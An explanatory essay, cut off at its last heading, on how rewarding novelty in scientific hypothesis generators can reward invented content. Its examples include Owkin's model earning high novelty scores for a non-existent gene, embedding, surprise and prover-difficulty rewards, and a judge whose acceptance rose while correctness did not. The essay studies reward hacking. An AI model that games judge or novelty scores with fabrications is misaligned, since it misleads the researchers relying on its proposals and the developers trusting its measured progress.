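# Rewarding hallucinated novelty: how a reward for new hypotheses can be met by invented ones

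## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for new hypotheses?

Hallucinated novelty is a failure that can occur when developers train or select language models to propose new scientific hypotheses. Developers need a score that rises when a hypothesis is new, and a common one measures how little the proposal resembles published work. Invented facts score very well on this measure. Nobody has published anything about a gene that does not exist, so a proposal to target it with a drug has no precedent, and the model can be rewarded for originality without having discovered anything.

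Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes how the biotechnology company trained a hypothesis generator that at one stage earned a high novelty score for a gene it had made up. Such generators are already commercial products. According to the trade publication R&D World, Google has begun to offer researchers one in its Gemini for Science suite, and several younger companies are building their own. Owkin is one of them.

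### Owkin's experiment

Owkin's engineers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to propose targets for cancer drugs. A target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. Given a question about a cancer, the model drafts a proposal with a biological mechanism, a group of patients and a plan for experiments.

The method was reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, and it produces outputs from prompts with some randomness. Each output receives a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. Training does not directly optimize for anything the developers care about but leave out of the reward.

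No formula can grade a drug target, so Owkin based its reward on scores from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare outputs. It set up five, all with access to web search. The novelty judge assessed whether an idea mirrors existing work. Another scored the scientific rationale, meaning the biological hypothesis, the pathway logic and the genetic evidence. The other three scored druggability (whether a drug can technically reach and act on the protein), clinical feasibility (how long approval would take) and revenue potential. Owkin combined the five scores into one reward.

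Before training, Owkin tested whether candidate judges gave the same idea the same score on repeated runs, and whether they could tell a good idea from an outstanding one. Scores for druggability and revenue were consistent, but scores for novelty and clinical feasibility varied more, even with the best models. Even consistent scores can be inaccurate, since a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a benchmark of novelty judgments, the models' written justifications agreed closely with those of human experts, but their scores diverged substantially from the experts' scores.

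To turn rewards into training, Owkin used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with those of the other answers in its group. In a made-up example, four proposals earn rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. The policy will now produce more of whatever set the last proposal apart, whether that was a real insight or a fictitious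 gene.

Comparison within a group has another weakness. If all four proposals name the same target, the comparison can't show whether a different target would have done better. Owkin ran into this early on, when after one epoch (one pass through the training questions) the model proposed the same protein, CXCR4, for every type of cancer. The engineers blamed a lack of variety among the sampled answers and restored a penalty that the original GRPO recipe includes but many recent versions drop to save computation. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the model before training. Owkin reports that the answers then stayed varied. However, a KL penalty only keeps a model near its starting point and does not test whether its proposals are true.

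### A gene called TREG3R

One early output was a proposal to "Target TREG3R with an ADC in hepatocellular carcinoma". An ADC, or antibody–drug conjugate, is an antibody that carries a toxic drug to particular cells, and hepatocellular carcinoma is the most common form of liver cancer. The proposal came with a good biological explanation and scored high on novelty, but no gene called TREG3R exists. The name looks plausible because Treg is the standard abbreviation for regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and many real receptor genes have names with an R at or near the end.

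This is a hallucination in the usual sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", and gives the example of a model that produced three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Owkin's starting model, Qwen3-8B, is not especially prone to this fault. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist and asked 21 models about them. On a subset of invented technical terms, Qwen3-8B failed to abstain in 4.9% of cases when asked whether the term exists, and in 9.1% when asked what it means, a wording that implies the term exists. Gemma 3 12B, a somewhat larger model, failed to abstain in 87% of cases when asked what the term means. We cannot infer from these rates how many genes Qwen3-8B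 would have invented before any training, because recognising an invented name in a question is a different task from supplying a name.

Owkin gives no such rate either, before or after training. It presents TREG3R as an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while failing to achieve, or undermining, what its designers wanted it to measure. The term does not imply that the model intended this. To show that the reward taught the model to invent genes, we would want to see inventions become more frequent during training. Without those rates, the anecdote shows only that the novelty score rewarded an invention.

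Owkin does not explain why a judge with web access rewarded fictitious genes, but its description of the novelty judge suggests an answer. That judge searches recent literature to check that nobody has explored the target in the relevant disease. A search for a fictitious gene finds nothing, just as it would for a real gene that everyone has overlooked. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots to abstain when asked about non-existent concepts, probably because a lack of matches suggests that the concept isn't real. A novelty judge can treat the same lack of matches as evidence that the proposal is new.

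Hallucinated novelty is a high novelty score given to fabricated or false content. This includes made-up names, but also a proposal that gives a real gene an imaginary role in liver cancer, which is much harder to catch.

To fix this, Owkin added a check that runs before the judges see a proposal. It looks up the proposed target in tables of known genes and verifies that the proposal answers the question. A proposal that fails gets a reward of 0. In the made-up example above, if the proposal with 0.8 named a fictitious gene, its reward would drop to 0, the group mean would fall to 0.3, and its advantage would go from about +1.6 to about −1.6. Training would then push the model away from the invention instead of towards it. Checking that a gene exists is enough to catch TREG3R, but it cannot confirm that blocking a real gene would help anyone with cancer.

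Training took 60 steps, or about three hours on two graphics processors. On questions held back from training, the mean reward rose from 0.47 to 0.63, while GPT-5, which had no training on the task, scored 0.57. Owkin concludes that the model moved from generic suggestions to specific targets that its scientists could test in the laboratory.

This is a company's account of its own product, and the final score is the average reward, so it comes from the same kind of judges that the model had just trained against. GPT-5 had not trained against this panel. Some of the rise may also reflect fewer zeros from the gene check, which would be a real but modest improvement. Owkin reports no laboratory test of any proposed target. A judge's scores can also rise without the answers becoming more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics against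 a judge that had no correct answers to compare with. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. Owkin's judges could search the web, so Zhou's figures do not carry over directly, but a search cannot find the answer for a hypothesis that is really new.

### False, old and empty novelty

A false claim can earn a novelty score it does not deserve. The same can happen with a true but old claim whose new wording hides its source, or with a new claim that has no content an experiment could confirm or refute.

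Machine-generated research often presents old ideas in new words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look for the source of each idea in 50 research documents written by language models, whereas earlier evaluations had assumed there was no plagiarism. A significant portion of the documents looked novel but turned out to be reworked versions of existing methods. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which presents a system of automated research agents, cites the finding as plagiarism in up to 24% of papers. When it checked its own best papers, three plagiarism detectors found no matches in the abstracts, and a manual reading found mostly variations on known algorithms. The detector results are not very reassuring, because Gupta and Pruthi tested similar tools and found them inadequate for detecting this kind of plagiarism. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues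 that unattributed reuse is intrinsic to how these models generate text, though for whole ideas rather than passages, this is more an expectation than a measurement.

Empty novelty is harder to identify. *Debate as Reward* (2026), a paper on training a generator of research ideas with reinforcement learning, reports many forms of reward hacking during training. It describes the general danger as a model gaming superficial markers of quality without substantive innovation. A hypothetical proposal to study tumours "through an adaptive multi-scale resilience framework" may match no earlier paper and contain no false statement, because it hardly states anything.

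The subject here is false novelty, but old ideas in new words and empty proposals also matter, because a check against one of these problems can push a model towards another. A search for prior work may catch a reworded method, but it lets a fabricated claim through because a fabrication has no prior work. If developers demand specific, testable predictions, vague proposals stop earning a reward, but specific predictions are easy to produce if they need not be true. Checking against a gene table rules out an invented gene such as TREG3R, but not an invented role for a real gene. A developer who feeds the model published papers to keep it close to the facts may get those papers back in other words. These points are inferred from incentives, and the strength of each effect has to be measured case by case.

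There is some evidence for the last of them. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues warn that relying heavily on retrieved papers draws ideas towards well-explored areas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested the effect on 45,000 ideas from ten models. Compared with prompts that included no literature, all five ways of retrieving papers reduced the diversity among ideas generated from the same papers, by 5.6% to 17.9%. When the comparison included ideas generated from different sets of papers, four of the five increased diversity, by 10.2% to 18.1%. So retrieval seems to tie ideas to whichever papers the model is given, which is a narrower problem than a general pull towards well-explored areas.

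### Why developers reward novelty at all

Discovery requires novelty, which is a reason to reward it despite the risk of hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in a simplified mathematical model of language generation, a system that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability. Their framework counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training data, so a true discovery missing from that source would also count as a hallucination. A model that never left its training data would avoid hallucination by this standard, but it would be useless for discovery. According to Shahhosseini and colleagues, novel ideas are arbitrary or incoherent if they lack value, and valuable ideas are redundant if they lack novelty.

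Without some pressure towards novelty, language models tend to return to similar ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models small sets of related work and compared the resulting ideas with those of human researchers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and concentrated heavily on combining existing approaches. This pattern held across model families and scientific fields. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which focuses more on new products than on science, reports that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people.

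These findings concern collections of ideas, but a novelty reward usually scores one idea at a time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites some controlled studies in which human raters found single ideas from language models about as novel as those of experts, but a set of such ideas can still be monotonous. Owkin's model settled on CXCR4 even though its reward, as the company describes it, already included a novelty judge. Each proposal may have looked reasonably new for its own type of cancer, with the repetition visible only to someone reading many proposals side by side. The KL penalty ended the repetition, although it does not measure novelty. Whether a novelty reward addresses the problem developers have in mind depends a good deal on what the score compares an idea with.

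## How is novelty turned into a reward, and what does each measure miss?

A novelty score has to compare an idea with something, usually published papers. The comparison can use a numerical measure of similarity or a language model that reads search results. A developer could also use the predictions of a fixed language model, or the failures of a program that tries to prove or predict the claim. Each can give an invented hypothesis a high score, but for different reasons, so fixing one may not fix another.

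### Distance from published papers

To compare texts by arithmetic, a program converts each text into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, computed by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

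The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when the arrows representing them point the same way and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. An idea counts as novel if its similarity to earlier papers is low.

*SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that measures novelty as distance from earlier papers. A language model receives a research problem and proposes an idea. The system then searches a collection of earlier papers for the 20 ideas most similar to the proposal. If any have a cosine similarity above 0.6, the system shows those to the model and tells it to propose something significantly different. This repeats until every similarity is below 0.6. The process revises the idea without training the model, but distance from the literature is already the criterion for success.

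Five annotators compared the revised ideas with the originals. In the best version, which used GPT-4, 88.9% of the ideas were substantially different after one round, but only 55.6% were more novel. The revisions were also longer, and the model tended to add fashionable components, as in "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". Wang and colleagues concede that the ideas were often "superficial recombinations of common concepts". One revised proposal, on finding boundaries in streamed speech, included a statement that it differed from existing research. The exact rates may not hold for newer models, but a loop that stops at a certain distance will accept padding that creates that distance.

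### Training on the distance: SGI-Bench

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses the same distance as a training reward. The paper mainly presents SGI-Bench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 scientific tasks, but it also describes an experiment with test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without an answer key. The original version of this technique rewarded answers that the model's own attempts agreed on. The Shanghai team instead rewarded novelty in research ideas.

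The team trained Qwen3-8B, the model that Owkin also used, with GRPO and groups of eight answers. For each idea $o$, an online search supplies $n = 4$ related papers $w_1, \dots, w_4$. The program computes the average similarity between the idea's embedding and those of the papers, and turns it into a score from 0 to 10:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{e}_{\text{idea}}, \mathbf{e}_{w_j}), \qquad S_{\text{inn}} = \mathrm{clip}\big((1 - S_{\text{avg}})\times 10,\ 0,\ 10\big)$$

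The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 10 with 10. The reward is then

$$R(o) = R_{\text{format}}(o) + R_{\text{novelty}}(o), \qquad R_{\text{novelty}}(o) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_{\text{inn}} > 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The format reward is 1 if the output puts its reasoning and its final proposal in separate, correctly marked parts, and 0 otherwise. The highest possible total is therefore 2. A score above 5 means the average similarity is below 0.5.

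In a made-up example, a proposal with no invented content has similarities of 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.49 to the four papers. The mean is 0.56, so the proposal scores 4.4 and earns no novelty reward. If the model then adds a signalling pathway that does not exist and the mean drops to 0.47, the score rises to 5.3 and the novelty reward to 1. The calculation does not account for whether the pathway exists or whether the proposal is relevant. A cake recipe with a mean similarity of 0.10 would score 9.0 and also earn 1.

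GRPO would amplify this. If all eight proposals have the correct format but only the one with the invented pathway passes the threshold, its advantage is about +2.6 and the others' are about −0.4. Once all eight pass, their rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no further training signal. The threshold is sensible in this respect, because a model earns no extra reward for drifting from 0.47 to 0.10. With a reward proportional to the score, the recipe would beat the invented pathway.

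Whether the recipe is rewarded as novel also depends on the search query. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* describes the reward without specifying whether the query is the original question or the model's idea. If it is the question, the program compares the recipe with four papers on, say, RNA, and finds little in common. If it is the idea, as in SciMON, the search would return texts about baking and the similarity would rise. The invented pathway is a more reliable way to score as novel with either query, because no paper describes it.

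A reward based on average similarity can also miss copying. A copy of one paper might have a similarity of 0.95 to its source and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to the others. The mean is 0.49, so the copy earns the novelty reward. SciMON would detect the copy because it tests each similarity separately.

Rewarding distance is not the same as rewarding falsehood, because an embedding captures topic and wording much better than truth. "Protein A activates protein B" and "protein A inhibits protein B" probably have very similar embeddings, although at most one of them is right in a given setting. A false claim in familiar words may therefore receive no reward, and the same may happen to a real discovery if the new part is one sentence in an otherwise conventional proposal.

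In the Shanghai experiment, the format reward nearly reached its maximum within a few steps, and the novelty reward then climbed steadily. The average novelty score of the ideas rose from 49.36 to 62.06. The paper compares two answers to a question about predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model proposed combining two existing components, contact maps and the energy functions of the Rosetta modelling software. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a differentiable physics engine and a module for estimating uncertainty. The paper counts this as structural innovation, and it might be, but the new parts are also the kind of components that GPT-4 added in SciMON's loop, and the paper does not report that anyone built the system.

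The results include no score for truth or feasibility after training, although SGI-Bench measures feasibility as well as effectiveness, novelty and detail. The benchmark defines novelty as the average of dissimilarity to related work and how often LLM judges prefer the idea to one written by an expert. If the figures of 49.36 and 62.06 follow this definition, half of the score is the sort of quantity the model had just been trained to increase. The results show that training raised measured novelty, but they are little evidence of whether the ideas got better.

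A feasibility score would have helped, but less than one might expect. Half of it measures how closely a proposal's steps match a standard workflow supplied by experts, so an unusual plan that would work can lose points. Effectiveness depends partly on how many of the experts' keywords appear. A conventional plan containing a fictitious pathway could score well on both. The paper acknowledges that novelty alone "risks ungrounded or implausible ideas" and recommends adding rewards for rigour and feasibility, and penalties for contradictions.

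### Judges that read the search results

An LLM judge can compare the claims in an idea with the claims in papers, which cosine similarity cannot do. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge of this kind, the Idea Novelty Checker. It collects a broad set of papers through keyword and snippet searches, then narrows them down with embeddings. A language model ranks the remaining papers by how well they match particular facets of the idea. Using examples labelled by experts, the checker then compares the idea with the best matches and explains its assessment. Its agreement was about 13% higher than that of existing approaches, and the ranking by facets was important for finding the right papers.

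This reduces a weakness that Wang and colleagues admitted in SciMON, whose novelty loop was only as good as its retrieval. Better retrieval helps catch old ideas in new words, but not fabrications. A thorough search might even make the judge more confident that a proposal about TREG3R is original.

These judges can at least flag a strange gene name if their rubric, the written list of criteria, includes that check. Owkin's novelty rubric, as far as the company describes it, did not include one. Many developers combine the novelty score with a score for feasibility or plausibility.

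*FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves ideas. A language model scores each idea on several criteria, including novelty and feasibility, and a program combines the scores into one number. The system keeps ideas with high combined scores and merges them with one another or mixes in patents from distant fields. On a benchmark of biomedical papers, the novelty score rose from 0.750 for the initial ideas to 0.825 for the evolved ones, while feasibility fell from 0.136 to 0.105.

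So feasibility declined although it was part of the reward. A merged score allows this because a gain in novelty can outweigh a loss in feasibility. I would not read too much into these numbers, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, evaluated the ideas and nobody tried them out. The trade-off also isn't universal, since VirSci, a competing system, scored below FlowPIE on both novelty and feasibility.

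### Work that a search cannot find

Published papers record only part of what researchers know. A dispute over an enzyme in September 2026 illustrates this. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched a large DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but its function is unknown.

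The enzyme was already known. According to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system. The agent had checked the literature before it reported the find. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) adds that a 2021 paper on one of these viruses had identified the enzyme but, by Anthropic's account, had not described the repeats or the neighbouring gene. Judged by a literature search, the finding was therefore new, but only in a narrow sense.

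Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished research described the same thing. The New York Times reported his doubts in an article reprinted as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre had used Claude extensively and had shared drafts of his dissertation with it through a private account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove that it had. He raises the possibility that the information somehow entered Claude's training, but finds it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the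 search than Anthropic's description suggests.

An unpublished dissertation does not turn up in a literature search, so a novelty reward would have scored the finding as new even if Mestre is right about everything. If private documents did enter a model's training data, a reward based on public papers would encourage the model to reproduce them. There is no public evidence that this happened here. In one way the case is the reverse of TREG3R, because the repeats exist in the DNA and only their novelty is in dispute, but a reward based on a literature search would count both as new.

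### Improbability under a fixed model

A developer can do without a search and ask how surprising a text is to a language model that no longer changes. Such a model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in view of the tokens before it. For an output $y$ of $N$ tokens, written in response to a prompt $x$, the average surprise is

$$U(y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

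The exponential of $U$ is perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026), for example, uses it to test how well models predict human interviewers' questions, where a low value is good. A novelty reward would instead favour high values.

A hypothetical sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, has an average surprise of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If an invented protein and its role replace four of those tokens, and each new token has a probability of 0.001, the average rises to 2.49. Twenty random tokens at 0.001 each would reach 6.9, so the measure rewards the invention but rewards gibberish far more.

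A surprise score may reward ordinary hallucinations less than a literature search does. A model usually hallucinates something that sounds likely, and if the reference is a frozen copy of the same model, the copy will also rate the invention as likely. TREG3R, for example, consists of familiar pieces in a familiar order. A true statement that contradicts common belief could easily be more surprising. This is an inference from how the score works, and someone would have to measure how large the effect is.

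The measure also works against the KL penalty, which Owkin used to keep its model close to the starting point. Suppose that the reference for both is the starting model, that the surprise bonus is the total over the output and has weight $\alpha$, and that the penalty has weight $\beta$. Averaged over the outputs of the policy $\pi$, the two terms add up to

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + (\alpha-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

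Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its outputs are. With equal weights, the surprise term vanishes and only a reward for variety remains. If $\alpha$ is larger, the policy gets more reward by moving towards text to which the starting model assigns low probability, which the penalty was meant to limit.

Because the reference model is never updated, a claim stays equally surprising no matter how often the policy repeats it. An invented claim that earns the reward once can therefore keep earning it throughout training.

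### Difficulty of proof or prediction

Some new statements are too obvious to be worth making. Perhaps nobody has ever written down the sum of two particular 30-digit numbers, but that sum would be a poor discovery. Developers therefore sometimes want to reward non-triviality, which means that a claim doesn't follow easily from what is known. A natural way to measure it is to have another program try to derive the claim and count how often it fails.

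In mathematics, the program could be an automated prover that makes $k$ attempts, of which $s$ succeed, and difficulty is $D = 1 - s/k$. Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts at each statement. If it succeeds every time in proving that the sum of two even numbers is even, the difficulty is 0. If it proves a hard theorem twice, the difficulty is 0.875. The statement that every odd number above 1 is prime is false (9 is a counterexample), so a sound prover fails all 16 times and the statement gets the maximum difficulty of 1.

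This is worse than ignoring truth, as a similarity score does, because every false statement now ranks above every theorem the prover can prove. True statements that the prover can't prove also get a 1, so the score doesn't separate them from false ones. The obvious fix is to count difficulty only when there is a proof, much as some training methods give a novelty bonus only for correct answers. But then a true conjecture that nobody can yet prove earns nothing.

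For claims about the world, a failed prediction is the counterpart of a failed proof. A reference model takes the background of a study as input and assigns a probability $q$ to the claimed result, and the reward is $-\log q$. A result with a probability of 0.9 earns about 0.1, and one at 0.05 earns about 3.0.

How easily the policy can game this reward depends on where the result comes from. If the policy just asserts the result, the easiest way to a high reward is to contradict well-established evidence, for instance by claiming that a drug which shrank tumours in all earlier trials makes them grow. The reference model assigns such a claim a low probability because it is probably false. If the result comes from an experiment, the policy can't invent it, and a surprising outcome is worth more. But measurement errors are also hard to predict, so a developer who rewards surprise will also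 reward noisy experiments unless someone repeats them.

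## Why does selecting for novelty also select for falsehood?

New hypotheses are less often true than familiar ones, so even if a judge assesses both equally well, a larger share of the new ones it accepts can be false. A claim close to established knowledge shares some of the evidence behind that knowledge, while a claim far from it usually has little evidence of its own, and there are many more wrong guesses than right ones.

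### The base-rate argument

A base rate is how common something is before anyone examines a particular case. Here it is the share of true hypotheses among all candidates, $p$. A filter, such as an LLM judge, accepts a share $t$ of the true hypotheses and a share $f$ of the false ones. The second share is its false-positive rate. Precision, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true, is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

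The numerator is the true hypotheses that get through, and the denominator is all the hypotheses that get through. The table applies the formula to batches of 1,000 hypotheses, using made-up numbers.

| Batch | $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hypotheses | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| Novel hypotheses, same judge | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40 | 285 | 12% |
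| Novel hypotheses after optimisation against the judge | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 48 | 855 | 5% |
| Novel hypotheses, much stricter judge | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.042 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The judge is the same in the first two rows, and precision falls from 73% to 12% only because fewer of the candidates are true. In the third row, training has made the proposals more convincing whether or not they are true, so the judge accepts nearly all of them. A candidate it accepts is then barely more likely to be true than any other candidate, and only 5% of all candidates are true. Whether training pushes $f$ that high has to be measured, though $f$ did rise in Zhou's experiment with grade-school mathematics. The last row shows that the judge's false-positive rate would have to fall from 30% to about 4% for half of the accepted novel hypotheses to be true.

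The same calculation is simpler in odds. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the odds after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which for a filter is $t/f$. Novel hypotheses in the table start at odds of 1 to 19. The original judge multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and the judge in the third row multiplies them by less than 1.06. A developer who tracks only the judge's approval rate would see the third row as progress.

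The assumed 5% isn't extreme. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* suggests that plausibly between 5% and 20% of the hypotheses psychologists tested were true, and psychologists had at least thought those hypotheses worth an experiment. The generator matters as much as the judge. If 20% of the generator's novel proposals were true, the original judge would reach a precision of 40%. If only 5% were true, the judge would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 6% to reach the same precision.

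### Ioannidis and false research findings

The argument is best known from medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to studies that claim a finding when a result is statistically significant. He wrote the base rate as $R$, the ratio of true to false relationships among those that a field tests. The probability that a claimed finding is true is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}$$

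PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision. A study's power, $1-\beta$, is its chance of detecting a relationship that exists, and $\alpha$, conventionally 0.05, is its chance of reporting one that doesn't. Substituting $R = p/(1-p)$, $1-\beta = t$ and $\alpha = f$ into the expression for PPV gives the formula above.

One of Ioannidis's examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which he expects about ten to be real. If a study with 60% power finds a variant significant, the probability that the link is real rises 12-fold, but only from 0.01% to 0.12%. He then adds bias, by which he means choices in design, analysis or reporting that turn a negative result into a positive one. If this happens to 10% of the analyses that should have come out negative, the probability falls to 0.044%. Bias makes a study accept more true relationships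 as well as more false ones ($t$ rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and $f$ from 0.05 to 0.145). Optimisation against a judge also increases both in the third row of the table.

Ioannidis concludes that research meant to generate hypotheses yields a smaller share of true findings than research meant to confirm them. He estimates that a finding from a well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working before the trial. A finding is extremely unlikely to be true if it comes from a search in which false relationships outnumber true ones a thousand to one. *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* similarly argues that lower prior odds ($R$) make published results in psychology less replicable, even if the studies have high power.

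In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but find Ioannidis's proof partly circular, because his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis answers that his equations work with any significance threshold and that the chance of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his own examples. A similar objection applies to judges, because the precision formula treats a proposal that barely passes the same as one with a top score. A judge whose high scores track truth is therefore more useful than the formula suggests.

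Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objects that nobody can know the prior probabilities. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that other critics found Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic. These are good reasons to doubt his claim that most published findings are false, which depends on the actual values of $R$ across medicine, but the effect of a low base rate doesn't depend on those values. Wren's problem is also less severe for a hypothesis generator, since a developer could estimate $p$ by testing a random sample of unfiltered proposals, at least where tests are affordable. The assumption that every hypothesis is either true or false is harder to get around, because a hypothesis can be partly right, as when a proposal for a cancer drug names the right target but gets the mechanism wrong.

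### Does human science reward surprise too?

Journals and readers may also favour surprising claims, and the best-known evidence of what that preference does comes from *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021). The study counted citations to 80 papers whose experiments three replication projects had repeated, covering psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

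Before the replications, experts bet on the results in prediction markets, and the prices predicted the outcomes well. Papers that the experts considered less likely to replicate also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting, although they concede that their data can't test this.

Andrew Gelman's blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) notes that the press release about the finding described non-replicable papers as cited "153 times more", although 153 is a difference between two averages, not a ratio. Gelman and his correspondent Carol Ting also object to classifying papers as replicable or not by whether a single replication reached a significance threshold. A true effect can miss the threshold by chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy themselves call a single replication a noisy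 measure.

A more serious problem is that other researchers have not found the same gap. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) reports that two other studies of the psychology replications found no difference in citations, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also report that the gap is small and not significant in psychology alone. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and found that citations did not predict success. Its sample includes projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left out because researchers had chosen which papers to repeat, so the two samples aren't fully comparable.

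The evidence is also mixed on whether papers are cited less after they fail to replicate. Coupé and Reed compared replicated economics papers with papers that had similar citation histories and found no citation penalty for failing. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers and estimated an average citation decline of 14%, which is not a large correction for findings that did not hold up.

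Citations are a poor measure of surprise. Dougherty and Horne had direct ratings of surprise for the 100 original findings that one psychology project tried to replicate, made by researchers who took part in the project. More surprising findings replicated less often, and the 95% interval for the effect excluded zero. But the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was close to 1, so the data do not clearly favour either. For cancer biology, the field of Owkin's generator, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* lists the link between surprise and replication among the questions still worth exploring. There is some evidence that surprising findings are less reliable, and weaker evidence that scientists reward them with citations.

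This pattern can arise even when reviewers are careful. A reader commenting on Gelman's post points out that a strange result is more likely to be a fluke and also attracts more attention, so reviewers who treated all papers alike would still produce the pattern. To prevent it, they would have to be stricter with surprising papers. Dougherty and Horne similarly argue that a claim less likely to be true needs more evidence. A novelty reward does the reverse if it lets a proposal pass with less evidence because it is new.

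Selection can also create a conflict between novelty and truth where none existed. Suppose the two are unrelated among submitted papers, and a journal accepts any paper that is either very novel or very well supported. Every published paper that isn't very novel will then be very well supported, but many of the very novel ones won't be. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they could not see the papers that journals rejected. A merged reward like Owkin's can create the same conflict.

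### When new claims are not less likely to be true

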